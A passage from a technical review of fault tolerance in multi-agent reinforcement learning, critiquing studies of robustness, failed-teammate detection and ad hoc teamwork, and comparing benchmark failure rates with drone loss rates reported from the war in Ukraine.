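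MARTA's benefit depended on team size, and the teams tested were small. In foraging with a fault probability of 0.2, MARTA did worse than plain QMIX with two agents but overtook it as the team grew to four. Mguni and colleagues attribute the two-agent result to a lack of spare agents, but the QMIX team had none either. A likelier explanation is that with two agents, every fault leaves the other agent without a working partner, so harsher training gives the pair less practice at cooperating.

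The faults are also much milder than the loss of a drone. With four agents, a fault probability of 0.1 means that faults replace only 2.5% of the team's actions, and a probability of 0.4 raises this to 10%. Losing one of four drones at the start removes 25%. In Traffic Junction, MARTA's score held up as the fault probability rose while plain QMIX's fell quickly, but the faults still affected one agent at a time, mostly for a single step.

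MARTA can make a fault last longer during training. After each faulty step, the fault ends with a fixed probability. The researchers tried probabilities from 0.5 to 0.95, so the average fault lasts between 1.05 and 2 steps. When a teammate will recover that quickly, the best response is often to wait for it, which is the wrong response to a destroyed drone.

The Switcher also never disables two agents at once. If each of eight drones has an independent 10% chance of being lost during a mission, two or more are lost in 19% of missions.

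Setting the ending probability to zero would make a fault last for the rest of the episode, and the simulator could then remove the agent. The Switcher would choose which drone the team loses and when. The cost would also need to change, because MARTA applies c again at every step that a fault continues. If the loss were permanent, this would tend to make the Switcher wait until late in the mission, when the loss matters least.

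## Whether robustness to one failure carries over to another

A team may meet faults that its designers did not train it to handle. MARTA trains teams with short faults in one agent at a time, but a real mission may bring a dead camera or the loss of three drones at once. In a 2025 study that used about 230,000 GPU hours, Li and colleagues examined whether teams that cope with one kind of disturbance also tend to cope with others.

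### 82,620 evaluations

The researchers trained teams with MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO that gives each agent its own policy. The 18 tasks come from four simulators:

- two robot hands that push, stack, turn or throw objects (six tasks);
- quadrotor swarms that fly in formation, avoid obstacles or swap places (six tasks);
- road traffic, where agents control the signals at 25 junctions or the speeds of cars in a line (three tasks);
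- power grids, where 6, 22 or 38 solar inverters keep the voltage within safe limits (three tasks).

Li and colleagues call these environments "real-world" because they model real robots or use recorded data, but the tests themselves ran in simulation.

The researchers trained every team without disturbances. They started with default training settings and changed one setting at a time, which gave 34 variants. Training each variant five times on each task produced 3,060 teams. They evaluated each team 27 times: once without any disturbance, 13 times during a disturbance and 13 times after one. The headline figure of 82,620 experiments is the total number of evaluations.

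Six of the 13 disturbances distort observations and six distort actions. Within each group, the distortion is random, greedy (the most harmful choice at each step) or learned by an adversary, and it affects either one agent or all of them. The thirteenth changes the environment, for example by adding obstacles, and its score is the worst of 50 sampled runs.

### Robustness and resilience

Li and colleagues define the two quantities as

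J_robust(π) = E_{u∼U} E_{s₀∼ρ₀} E_{π,u} [ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

J_resilient(π) = E_{u∼U} E_{s_u∼ρ_u} E_π [ Σ_{t≥t_u} γᵗ rₜ ].

The disturbance u is drawn from the set U, and s₀ is an ordinary starting state drawn from ρ₀. The state s_u, drawn from ρ_u, is the damaged state in which the disturbance has left the team at step t_u. Robustness concerns how the team works while the disturbance continues, whereas resilience concerns how it works undisturbed after starting from s_u.

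A policy can have one without the other. In one quadrotor task, two drones fly to separate goals while an attacker slightly distorts both drones' readings. They reach the right area but drift off their goals, because the errors keep upsetting their fine control. Once the distortion ends, they fly to their goals accurately, so this policy is resilient but not robust. (The paper's appendix prints the headings of its two examples the wrong way round.)

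In the other example, two drones share one goal among obstacles. The policy is fairly robust to more and larger obstacles, which cause only minor collisions. But in the resilience test, where the drones start close to the goal, one accelerates too hard and overshoots, and neither settles properly. Li and colleagues attribute this to state aliasing, in which the policy fails to distinguish situations that look alike but need different responses. The drones start farther away in the ordinary tests, so training probably included few short approaches. Training with more varied starting positions might fix this, just as varied team sizes prepared the data-harvesting drones for losing teammates.

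Resilience in this sense requires the disturbance to end, so it applies to a drone that freezes and then restarts but not to one that is destroyed. The survivors' score after a permanent loss measures robustness, however well they regroup.

The test design also links the two scores, because each team starts the resilience test in the state it reached under disturbance. The worse a team copes with the disturbance, the worse its starting position. To measure recovery alone, researchers would have to start every team from the same damaged states.

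### Does a good team cope better?

A team's undisturbed score was strongly linked to its score under mild disturbances, but the link weakened almost linearly as disturbances did more damage. The amount of damage accounts for about 72% of the variation in the link's strength for robustness and 58% for resilience (correlations of 0.85 and 0.76). Li and colleagues therefore recommend ordinary tuning against mild disturbances and dedicated methods against severe ones.

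Some of this pattern could have simple statistical causes. A team that never learned its task scores badly with or without a disturbance, which strengthens the link between the two scores when disturbances are mild. When a disturbance ruins almost every team, the scores bunch near the bottom and no longer reflect differences in ordinary skill. The practical advice still holds, because a high undisturbed score is no evidence that a team will survive a severe fault.

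The straight-line pattern was weak for disturbed actions, mainly because MADDPG teams were unusually robust to them. MADDPG adds noise to its agents' actions throughout training, so its teams are trained with slightly wrong actions from start to finish. MAPPO and HAPPO explore less as training goes on and end with more predictable policies.

MAPPO and HAPPO did better than MADDPG with disturbed observations. Li and colleagues attribute this to the two algorithms' centralised critics, but MADDPG has one too, so something else must be the cause. Overall, the three algorithms did not differ significantly in robustness or resilience.

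### From faulty actions to faulty sensors

Li and colleagues correlated the teams' scores under each disturbance with their scores under every other disturbance. The correlations were significantly lower between disturbances of different kinds (observations, actions and environment) than between disturbances of the same kind. They were also lower between disturbances of one agent and disturbances of all agents. A team that tolerates slightly wrong actions from every agent may therefore do badly when one agent's sensors fail.

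The finding about kinds of disturbance is better supported than the finding about disturbing one agent versus all. Judging by the published test statistics, the comparison of kinds used 156 correlations and the comparison of one agent with all used 144. But 13 disturbances form only 78 different pairs, and the 12 that affect either one agent or all form only 66, so the tests probably counted each pair twice. Correcting for that would roughly halve the statistics, and only the difference between kinds would remain significant at the 5% level.

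The size of the disturbances also complicates the second comparison. A disturbed agent follows the bad policy with a weight of 0.2 when it is the only one disturbed, and 0.1 when all agents are. In a team of two quadrotors, both cases replace 10% of the team's actions. With 38 inverters, disturbing one agent replaces about 0.5% of the actions, while disturbing all of them replaces 10%. The low correlation may partly reflect this difference in size.

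Low correlations among ordinary teams also do not prove that training against one fault fails to help with another. Li and colleagues support that claim with evidence from earlier methods. EIR-MAPPO, trained against hostile actions, remained vulnerable to disturbed observations, although it still outperformed the other methods on average. M3DDPG, trained on small shifts in every agent's actions, fails when one agent behaves very badly.

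WALL is a partial counterexample, because its teams resisted random attacks and ROMANCE's attackers without training with either. But all of those attacks force harmful actions on agents for short periods. The result shows that robustness can carry over between similar faults, but not whether it extends to broken sensors or destroyed teammates.

### How much training settings matter

In 9 of the 18 tasks, changing a single training setting affected the scores more than changing the algorithm. Li and colleagues measured the gain from a new setting as

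(R_new − R_default) / (R_default − R_untrained),

where R is the reward. A gain of 50% means that the new setting improves on the default by half as much as the default improves on an untrained team. If the default team has barely learned anything, the denominator is small and the percentage can be enormous. A single change of setting shifted robustness by as much as 1,123% on one task, so the researchers limited extreme values before averaging.

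| Change | Gain without disturbance | Gain in robustness | Gain in resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 2.85% | 13.62% | 2.48% |
| Best settings for each task | 52.60% | 34.78% | 60.34% |
| The same settings, used with ERNIE | 89.43% | 65.83% | 82.96% |

Li and colleagues used early stopping, which here means keeping the best saved copy of a team instead of the last one. The last copy may be a poor choice because robustness and resilience often keep changing after undisturbed performance levels off. They kept the copy with the highest sum of all three scores, which can't be lower than the last copy's sum. The size of the gain would be more informative if they had chosen the copy with one set of disturbances and tested it with another.

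They also chose the best settings for each task using the same scores they report. If 20 settings were equally good and chance moved their measured scores by 5 points (one standard deviation), the best would look about 9 points better than average. The ERNIE results are stronger evidence because the researchers trained new teams for them, using settings already chosen on the plain algorithms. Luck in the first runs would not carry over to the new ones.

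A team can score higher under a disturbance and still lose more points to it. Suppose an untrained team scores 0, and the default team scores 100 without a disturbance and 80 with one. Applying the average gains from the second row raises the default team's scores to about 153 and 108. The tuned team is better in both conditions, but the disturbance now lowers its score by 45 points instead of 20.

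Training the critic faster than the policies helped fairly consistently. The learning rate sets how far each update moves a network, and the default was 0.0005 for both. Raising the critic's rate to 0.005 lets it adjust to each change in the policies before they change again, so the policies don't learn from scores based on how the team used to play.

Parameter sharing, where all agents use one network, lowered scores on average but helped in the traffic tasks, where the agents do similar jobs. In a side experiment without disturbances, sharing raised the average reward from 11.6 to 18.6 on the StarCraft map 3m, but lowered it from about 28,300 to 19,300 on a simulated running robot with six differently placed joints.

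Drones that share a network can also share its weaknesses. If a reading makes one drone turn the wrong way, it will do the same to every other drone that receives it, so an attacker needs to find the flaw only once. Separate networks are less likely to have identical flaws. Li and colleagues make a similar argument, but their experiments do not separate this effect from the difficulty of learning specialised roles with one network. For identical drones, sharing helps after a loss because each survivor has learned from experience in every position. F-MADDPG's drones share one policy and finished their missions after losses.

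Other recommendations look less reliable. Two changes helped on average when made on their own: switching to Leaky ReLU, a function inside the network that lets weak negative signals through, and turning off generalised advantage estimation (GAE), a standard way of smoothing the critic's feedback. But both had negative weights in the researchers' analysis of combined settings, and turning off GAE cut the reward on the running robot by about two-thirds.

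### Faults at one-fifth strength

The study barely touches on the complete failure of a teammate, because the quadrotors never have to take over another's work. At a weight of 0.2, if the simulator draws afresh at each step, a quadrotor would misbehave on about 320 of an episode's 1,600 steps, in bursts averaging 1.25 steps.

The paper is inconsistent about one of its 13 disturbances, the learned adversary. The main text gives a weight of 0.2 for all disturbances of a single agent's actions, but the appendix says the adversary controls its agent with probability 1. Either way, no agent permanently freezes or disappears, and the disturbances affect either one agent or all of them. The main study also leaves out QMIX and VDN, which most of the StarCraft experiments on failed teammates use.

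### What a sound test needs

Researchers could test directly whether robustness carries over between kinds of failure. They would train one group of teams without failures and one group each with removals, freezes, random faults and adversarial teammates, then test every group under all five conditions. Each trained team would need a new adversary, because resisting a familiar one is weak evidence of robustness. With ten training runs per group, this takes 50 teams per task, plus their adversaries. Li and colleagues trained more teams than that, about 170 per task.

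Some studies include parts of this design. Lamenza and colleagues tested every policy at every failure rate, including zero, and found that training with more failures gave no consistent benefit, but the only kind of failure they tested was removal. *Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints* (2025), which describes MARTA, includes a test level where faults follow a different distribution than in training.

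A sound test also needs several simultaneous losses, with a separate score for each number of lost agents. Let w_f be the success rate when f of n agents fail. If agents fail independently with probability p, the overall success rate is

W(p) = Σ_f C(n, f) pᶠ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᶠ w_f,

where C(n, f) is the number of ways to choose f agents out of n. In an invented example, eight drones succeed in 95% of missions with no losses, 80% with one, 50% with two and 10% with three or more. The formula gives an overall success rate of 79% at p = 0.1 and 41% at p = 0.3. Readers could then calculate the result for whatever loss rate they expect, which a single average at one failure rate does not allow.

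More training runs let the test detect smaller differences. Suppose the scores of separately trained teams have a standard deviation of 10 points, which is plausible for StarCraft with failures. A standard t-test then requires the following gaps between two methods to detect a difference.

| Training runs per method | Smallest significant gap (5% level) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 23 points |
| 5 | 15 points |
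| 10 | 9 points |
| 20 | 6 points |

Many gains in published comparisons are smaller than 15 points, and most of those comparisons use five or fewer training runs. Running more test episodes with the same trained teams does not make up for having so few runs, because the variation comes from training.

Studies also need to report each method's score without failures. A team that wins 50% of battles with a frozen teammate might win 95% without the fault, or still only 50%. This score can also show whether a method does better under faults only because it plays better in general, as may be the case with IBAL.

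A fair comparison requires giving the baseline and the new method the same number of tuning trials and choosing their settings on failures that do not appear in the final test. Li and colleagues' gains from changing settings alone are large enough to be mistaken for the effect of a new algorithm. Researchers who try 16 settings for their own method and one for plain QMIX will probably find an improvement even if the method does nothing.

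### Existing benchmarks

Public benchmarks meet some of these requirements. Guo and colleagues built MARLSafe in 2022 because earlier attacks tested only one aspect of a team, such as its observations, actions or rewards. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) goes further, with over 60 tasks, 12 of them for several agents. Users can disturb observations, actions, rewards or the environment at any step or episode, and can restrict the disturbance to testing so that the team has not trained with it.

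The published multi-agent results cover much less of this range. Gu and colleagues tested MAPPO and a version of PPO in which agents learn independently, both on one simulated running robot with two agents controlling its six joints. Training and testing used the same disturbances, so the results do not show how the teams handle unfamiliar ones. Disturbing only some of the agents did less harm than disturbing all of them. Since these agents are parts of one body, the closest equivalent to a lost teammate would be a limp leg, which the experiments did not test.

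*MAGMA-Bench* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026) tests teams of robots with different abilities. Actions may fail, tasks may stop partway and the mission may change while the robots work. It evaluates AI models that plan tasks, not policies trained by MARL. Even the strongest models failed in a substantial share of episodes without disturbances, and disturbances lowered their success rates further. The undisturbed scores are needed to tell how much of the failure rate is due to the disturbances.

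Lamenza and colleagues' data-harvesting simulator is closer to the test needed for permanent losses because several drones can fail in one mission, but its task is too forgiving.

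## Detecting a failed teammate and adapting to it

Most of the training methods described so far prepare survivors for a failure without identifying the failed teammate. A survivor that cannot tell a broken partner from a silent or distant one must either keep relying on it or cover for it in every mission. In a hypothetical example, relying on the partner earns 10 points if it works and 2 if it is broken, while covering for it earns 6 either way.

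| Chance that the partner works | Always rely | Always cover | Perfect detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.92 | 6 | 9.96 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 6 | 9.6 |
| 50% | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Detecting failures helps very little when they are rare, unless relying on a broken teammate is disastrous. A real detector helps less than a perfect one because it reacts late and makes mistakes.

Missing heartbeat messages can reveal that a drone has been destroyed, but a frozen or erratic drone may keep sending them, so its teammates have to judge it by its behaviour.

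### Predicting a teammate's next action

Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023), in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent i a small recurrent network for every teammate j. From agent i's own observations, the network predicts how likely teammate j is to take each available action. It learns this from 20,000 normal episodes, after the team has finished training. During a mission, agent i computes a normality score over the last w steps,

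c = (1/w) Σ log [ p(aⱼ) / max p(a) ],

where p(aⱼ) is the predicted probability of the action that j took and max p(a) is that of the likeliest action. Agent i flags j when the score drops below a threshold.

Suppose the network gives attacking a probability of 60%, retreating 30% and standing still 1%. Attacking scores 0, retreating scores log(0.3/0.6) ≈ −0.7 and standing still scores −4.1, so the average score of a frozen teammate soon falls. If the network cannot predict j's action and rates all actions as equally likely, any action scores 0.

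The detector needs no messages, but agent i must be able to observe teammate j's actions or infer them from j's movements, so it cannot monitor teammates beyond sensor range. A team of eight also needs 8 × 7 = 56 networks.

Detection studies usually report the AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random attacked episode as more suspicious than a random normal one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. When an adversary controlled one agent's actions, Kazari and colleagues measured an AUC of 1 on the StarCraft maps 2s3z and MMM, and 0.98 in predator-prey and Level-Based Foraging.

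On MMM, where a battle can last 150 steps, detection took fewer than 10 steps on average, with almost no false alarms. When the attack began partway through the battle, detection took up to about 20 steps, because the score was averaged over the whole battle and so earlier normal actions diluted the abnormal ones. Averaging over a shorter window reduces this dilution but makes the score noisier, so the threshold must be lower to avoid false alarms, and a lower threshold can slow detection.

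The researchers also trained an adversary to do damage while keeping its normality score high. In most tasks it could avoid detection only by acting much like a healthy agent, which limited the harm. The exception was foraging, where one attack did as much damage as the unrestricted adversary and the detector caught it only about 20% of the time. When a task needs precise cooperation, a small change in one agent's behaviour can ruin the result.

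### Random faults are harder to detect

A later version, which Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed for continuous actions such as motor forces, avoids the dilution. It replaces the average with CUSUM, a running total of unusual behaviour:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + (m − zₜ)/σ − δ).

Here zₜ is the score of the latest action, m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that score under normal behaviour, and δ is a small allowance. Normal actions keep the total near zero, so a long period of normal behaviour does not delay the alarm. If the predicted actions follow a Gaussian distribution, m = −d/2 and σ = √(d/2) in every situation, where d is the number of values in an action.

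For a walking robot with d = 4, m is −2 and σ is about 1.41. With δ = 0.5, an action that scores −6 adds 2.3 to the total, so five such actions would push the total past a threshold of 10 and trigger an alarm. A second total detects behaviour that matches the prediction suspiciously well.

The table shows average team rewards and AUCs when one agent acts at random or follows a learned worst-case policy. In Multiwalker, robots carry a package together. Tag and World Comm are pursuit games, and in Pistonball a row of pistons moves a ball.

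| Task | Reward, no fault | Reward, random | Reward, worst case | AUC, random | AUC, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker | −12.7 | −75.6 | −107.6 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Tag | 101.8 | 68.1 | 64.9 | 0.843 | 0.993 |
| World Comm | 37.6 | 30.4 | 26.7 | 0.677 | 0.995 |
| Pistonball | 228.6 | 202.1 | 83.1 | 0.997 | 0.999 |

Kazari and colleagues conclude that only attacks with very limited impact can escape detection, but their results for random actions do not fully support this. In World Comm, random actions did two-thirds as much damage as the worst case, yet the detection AUC was only 0.677. In Tag, they did 91% as much damage, with an AUC of 0.843. Broken hardware is more likely to resemble the random agent than the worst-case one, so these lower AUCs are more relevant to ordinary faults. Neither study tested a frozen agent.

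The 2025 detector caught damaging attacks in under five steps on average, excluding episodes where it missed the attack. The 2023 average counts a missed attack as lasting until the end of the episode, so the two figures are not comparable.

Watching the teammate's actions was essential. When agents looked only for anomalies in their own observations, the AUC was between 0.5 (chance) and 0.61. The number of networks is less of an obstacle, because having all the observers of an agent share one network worked about as well and would reduce the number from 56 to eight.

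### Why a healthy agent can be flagged first

An agent that reacts to a broken teammate may start to behave strangely too, as the disrupted Marine did in StarCraft. Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, try to trace such a failure to the agent where it began.

Their method first measures how fragile each agent's decision is. Let J(o) be −log π(a* | o), where a* is the action that the policy currently prefers given observation o. The method nudges the observation by a small amount η and calculates

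L = J(o + η) − [J(o) + ∇J(o) · η],

the difference between the true value of J and a straight-line prediction. A large L means that a small change in the observation could abruptly change the agent's decision. The method flags an agent when L leaves the range seen in fault-free runs.

L depends on an agent's policy and observations, not on the action it carries out. If an attack overrides an agent's action, that agent's own L may stay normal, while a sensitive teammate receives unusual observations and its L crosses the threshold first. In one example with five agents, agent 3 was attacked from step 5 to step 8. The method flagged agent 1 at step 7, while agent 3's L stayed fairly close to normal.

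To correct such errors, the method uses the critic to calculate how strongly each teammate's action affects the flagged agent's value. It keeps only the moments when the critic's curvature indicates that a deviation would grow, and weights them by how unstable the teammate was. It then moves to the teammate with the strongest influence and repeats the search until it finds no stronger source. In the example, the search led back to agent 3.

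The table gives the results as percentages. Simple Spread is the cooperative navigation task, and HATRPO is an algorithm that limits the size of each policy update.

| Task and algorithm | First flag correct | Wrong flags corrected | Correct after tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread, 3 agents, MADDPG | 95.7 | 66.9 | 98.6 |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents, HATRPO | 99.1 | 66.7 | 99.4 |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents, MADDPG | 88.1 | 40.1 | 92.8 |
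| Simple Spread, 5 agents, HATRPO | 98.9 | 48.6 | 99.2 |
| StarCraft, 3 agents, MADDPG | 84.0 | 70.8 | 88.2 |
| StarCraft, 3 agents, HATRPO | 94.8 | 67.7 | 98.3 |

The high final accuracy comes mostly from the first flag. Once a flag is known to be wrong, picking one of the other agents at random would be right 50% of the time in a team of three and 25% in a team of five, so the correction rates are only moderately better than guessing. If all wrong flags were of this kind, correcting 70.8% of the 16% that were wrong should give MADDPG an accuracy of about 95% in StarCraft, but its accuracy was 88.2%. Tracing may have overturned some correct flags.

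This method is better suited to investigating failures after a mission than to making decisions during one. It needs the agents' policies, their observations and a critic that takes every agent's actions as input, and it assumes that each failure starts with a single agent. Shefin and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for fault-free missions. Engineers could use the traced pathways to find which agents depend too heavily on one another, then retrain the team.

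Kazari and colleagues count false alarms only in episodes without an attack, so they do not measure how often their detector flags a healthy agent that is reacting to a faulty one.

### What a false alarm costs

Suppose a detector checks each of eight healthy agents once per step and wrongly flags it with probability 0.001. Over a 100-step mission, the team excludes a given healthy agent with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%, and at least one of the eight with probability 1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

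If all seven teammates check each agent separately, the voting rule makes a large difference.

| Rule for exclusion | A given healthy agent excluded | At least one of eight excluded |
|---|---|---|
| One check per step | 9.5% | 55% |
| Any of seven observers raises an alarm | 50% | 99.6% |
| At least two of seven raise an alarm at the same step | 0.2% | 1.7% |

These figures assume that false alarms are independent, but observers that share a network and watch the same odd manoeuvre will often make the same mistake. If they always did, all three rules would exclude a healthy agent in 55% of missions. Both detectors from Kazari and colleagues used the "any observer" rule in their main tests, although the 2025 paper mentions requiring several observers.

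Even a detector that catches every real failure can exclude mostly healthy agents. With one check per step and a crash rate of 1%, the team averages 0.08 real failures per mission but excludes about 0.75 healthy agents, so nine in ten exclusions are mistakes. At a crash rate of 10%, nearly half of exclusions are still mistakes.

To keep wrongful exclusions below 1% of missions, the detector could make only one mistake in about 80,000 checks. Kazari and colleagues report some detection times at a false-positive rate of 1% per episode. That rate appears to cover alarms about one chosen agent. If so, a team of eight would have a false alarm in 7.7% of episodes.

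How much a false alarm harms the team depends on the response. Withdrawing one of eight healthy units from an even battle does as much harm as losing it. Leaving the suspected unit in place and having a neighbour cover its most important work does less harm, and the team can reverse that decision if the alarm proves false.

### Cutting off a suspect

The studies by Kazari and colleagues test only detection. *BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) also tests a response, using simulated traffic lights that exchange messages. Its detector summarises each light's behaviour and communication over a whole run, then flags the lights that differ most from the rest. It cannot react until it has collected a run of data, and in the tests it is given the share of lights that are faulty.

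With 10 of 100 traffic lights stuck on one phase, the detector's AUC was 0.982, but its F1 score, which combines missed faults and false alarms, was 0.76. The detector flags exactly as many lights as are faulty, so this F1 score means that it missed about 24% of the faulty lights and that about 24% of the lights it flagged were healthy. Against random sensor noise, its average AUC was 0.541 with 100 lights and 0.488 with 25, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

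Murimi's method cut the communication links to traffic lights flagged as faulty, without retraining the others. It did not meet the success criteria set in advance, and in one test with random noise it made traffic significantly worse. One likely reason is that a detector no better than chance mostly cuts off healthy lights. Even with perfect detection, ignoring a stuck light's messages does not get traffic moving through its junction. The neighbouring lights would have to redirect or hold back cars, which they may never have learned to do.

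### Choosing a response from known partner types

Ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent must cooperate with teammates it has never trained with, offers a more flexible response. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) divides the problem into representing what the agent knows, modelling its teammates, choosing actions and adapting to changes. A common approach is to prepare a response to each of several known types of teammate, then work out which type is present. *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (2023) describes one such method, PLASTIC, which identifies the type by Bayesian updating.

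For a drone team, the types could be "working", "frozen", "random" and "hostile". Suppose a working drone stays still on 20% of steps, a frozen one stays still on every step, and the observer starts with a 1% belief that its partner is frozen. Each step the partner stays still multiplies the odds that it is frozen by 5. The belief reaches 56% after three such steps and 97% after five.

That calculation assumes the partner was frozen from the start. If the partner had moved even once before breaking down, the observer would have permanently ruled out "frozen", because a frozen drone never moves. The model must therefore allow a partner's type to change during the mission. A 2019 method in the same overview is designed to detect when a teammate's behaviour changes.

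Most such methods also need to observe teammates' actions. *Making Friends in the Dark* (2023) proposes one that doesn't, but it assumes that nobody joins or leaves the team, which is false when drones are destroyed during a mission.

Hostile partners have had little attention in this field. Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly (2022), in *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries*, found only one earlier study of them. They report no experiments, but point out that an agent may need to treat an adversary differently from a partner that is merely unskilled. For example, a clumsy drone may still be worth helping, but helping a hostile one could draw more of the team into a trap. An agent that correctly detects a problem can therefore still do harm if it mistakes one kind of partner for the other. Fujimoto and colleagues recommend that researchers specify how often adversaries join a team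 and how varied they are, but a library of partner types still can't include every hostile strategy.

### Tolerating failures without identifying them

A policy that works whether or not a partner has failed does not need to detect failures. In the two-button task, the crash-trained agent from Zhao and colleagues presses both buttons without knowing whether its partner is frozen, so it spends no time on detection and cannot exclude a healthy partner by mistake.

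Sun and Wang show in theory that a team can also learn during its missions without finding out which members are compromised. Their learner uses only the planned actions, the rewards and the visible states. Over K missions, its expected total shortfall from the best guaranteed score is at most about

H² S √(AK) + D,

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps per mission, S the number of states and A the number of joint actions. D measures how much milder the attacks were than the worst possible ones, since mild attacks reveal little about severe ones. If D is zero, four times as many missions halve the bound on the average shortfall.

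This guarantee is far from practical for a drone team. It requires a central controller and holds only if the same members stay compromised throughout. The eight Marines on 8m have 816 million joint actions, so √A alone is about 29,000.

Tolerating failures without identifying them works less well when the right action depends on which teammate has failed. If any of seven teammates might be broken, a survivor can't cover all their positions at once, but it can take over one position if it knows which is empty. F-MADDPG's drones knew this immediately, without having to detect the failure. EIR-MAPPO takes a middle course by feeding a belief about each teammate into the policy, so a small suspicion can change an agent's behaviour slightly without excluding that teammate.

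Kazari et al. and Murimi each compare their detectors with other detectors, not with teams trained to tolerate faults. A direct comparison would subject teams that use detectors and teams trained to tolerate faults to the same failures, and measure the final reward both in those missions and in missions without failures. Adding a third team that is always told which agents have failed would show how much the reward could still improve with better detection.

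## Benchmark failure rates beside drone losses in combat

Zhao and colleagues tested crash rates of up to 10% in StarCraft, and most adversarial tests make only one agent faulty. Estimates of drone losses in the war in Ukraine reach 90%. Combat loss rates are hard to compare with benchmark failure rates because they may cover one flight, one launch or several months of war. They may also count anything from drones that were shot down to drones that found no target.

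### Four ways to lose a drone

Figures from the war often combine outcomes that would be separate events in a simulator:

- Gunfire, a missile or another drone brings the drone down, which is removal.
- Jamming cuts its radio link or satellite navigation. It may then crash, hover, drift or fly home, so jamming can cause removal, a freeze or erratic behaviour.
- A motor, battery or piece of software fails, with the same range of results.
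- A one-way attack drone destroys itself on its target. The team has one drone fewer, but nothing has gone wrong.

Figures for drones consumed include those deliberately flown into targets. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* reports that Ukraine's armed forces consumed more than 200,000 drones a month on average in 2025, up from about 10,000 a month in 2024. Many were FPV (first-person-view) drones, which a pilot steers through video goggles and can fly straight into a target. Much of the consumption was therefore intended, so the total is a poor measure of how often drones fail.

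### Reconnaissance drones, flight by flight

The best-known estimate of losses per flight covers the first months of the war. In *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting* (2022), Zabrodskyi and colleagues estimate that Ukrainian quadcopters lasted about three flights on average and fixed-wing drones about six. Ukrainian forces lost about 90% of the drones they used between February and July 2022. The estimates are based on data from Ukraine's General Staff, much of it still secret. The publisher, RUSI (the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank), advises readers to treat the report as testimony, not as an academic study.

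To convert a drone's life into a risk, suppose it has the same chance q of being lost on every flight. The average number of flights, including the last, is then

L = Σₖ k q (1 − q)^(k − 1) = 1/q,

so q = 1/L. A life of three flights means a 33% loss per flight, and a life of six means 17%. If the estimates left out the final flight, the rates would be 25% and 14%. They are also averages over good and bad crews. According to Zabrodskyi and colleagues, skilled crews who used terrain to shield their drones kept them longer.

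The 90% figure is the loss over five months, not the risk of a single flight. At a loss rate of 33% per flight, a group of drones shrinks by 90% after about six flights each, and at 17% after about 13. Monthly totals also cover many flights. The Washington Post's *The Ukraine war is revolutionizing military technology. Whoever masters it wins* (2023) cited a RUSI estimate that Ukraine was losing 10,000 drones a month. If each drone lasted three flights on average, that would mean roughly 30,000 flights a month.

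Many drones came back without achieving anything. Zabrodskyi and colleagues estimate that only about a third of missions succeeded. If that share applied to quadcopters, and every lost quadcopter failed its mission, losses would explain only half of the failures. In the other half, the drone survived but found no target at the expected place, had its sensors dazzled or lost its navigation to jamming. Some drones flew without transmitting, to avoid detection, and their pictures arrived after the enemy had moved. Drones that survive but fail in these ways are closer to frozen or half-blind teammates than to removed ones.

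The British Army lost drones at a similar rate per flight in Iraq. According to Small Wars Journal's *Are Expensive Droned Numbered?* (2026), it flew its Phoenix drone on 138 sorties during the 2003 invasion and lost 23 aircraft, or 17% per sortie. Another 13 came back damaged. Counting the damaged aircraft as failures too raises the rate to 26%.

Drone losses are much rarer without enemy fire. The same article reports that the army lost eight Watchkeeper drones to accidents in just under 4,000 flight hours, about one every 500 hours. The army also lost nine Hermes 450s in 86,000 hours over Iraq and Afghanistan, about one every 9,600 hours. At these rates, 0.4% and 0.02% of two-hour flights would end in a loss. A benchmark crash rate of 1% to 10% is high compared with accident rates for large military drones, but low compared with loss rates near a capable enemy. Cheap quadcopters may well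 break down more often than these aircraft.

### Small drones near the front

Small Wars Journal also gives the highest general estimate. It reports that about 16,000 to 17,000 small drones take off in Ukraine each day and that roughly 80 to 90% do not complete their missions. This includes failures from any cause, such as shootdowns, jamming and technical faults. The article gives no source and does not specify whether the estimate covers one side's drones or both. Some drones that fail their missions presumably return, so 80 to 90% is better read as an upper limit on losses.

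Two Ukrainian figures allow a rough check of the estimate that 80 to 90% of attack drones fail. Army Technology (2026) reports Ukraine's claim of 819,737 drone strikes in 2025. At more than 200,000 drones a month, Ukraine used over 2.4 million that year, so there were at most about 34 recorded strikes for every 100 drones used. This is consistent with most attack drones failing, but it can't confirm the 80 to 90% rate, because some of the drones were for reconnaissance and a reusable bomber can strike several times.

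Jamming alone does not seem to explain the failures. Some FPV drones use a fibre-optic cable instead of a radio link, so, as Molloy explains, their link cannot be jammed. Yet Army Technology reports that fibre-optic drones miss their targets as much as 80% of the time. The figure is second-hand and gives the top of a range. If it is even roughly right, many failures would still be likely in a swarm that needed no radio.

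### Interception rates in 2026

Ukraine publishes both the number launched and the number stopped for some Russian drones, so the share stopped can be calculated per launch. Most long-range attacks use Shaheds, one-way drones of Iranian design. In 2025, 15 to 20% of Shaheds hit their targets, according to *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October* by the American think tank CSIS.

The February and April 2026 rates below are from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026), a German political foundation. The other 2026 figures are from the General Staff. UA.News reported those for October in *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) and those for late November in *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*, and Libertad Digital reported those for front-line drones in *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026).

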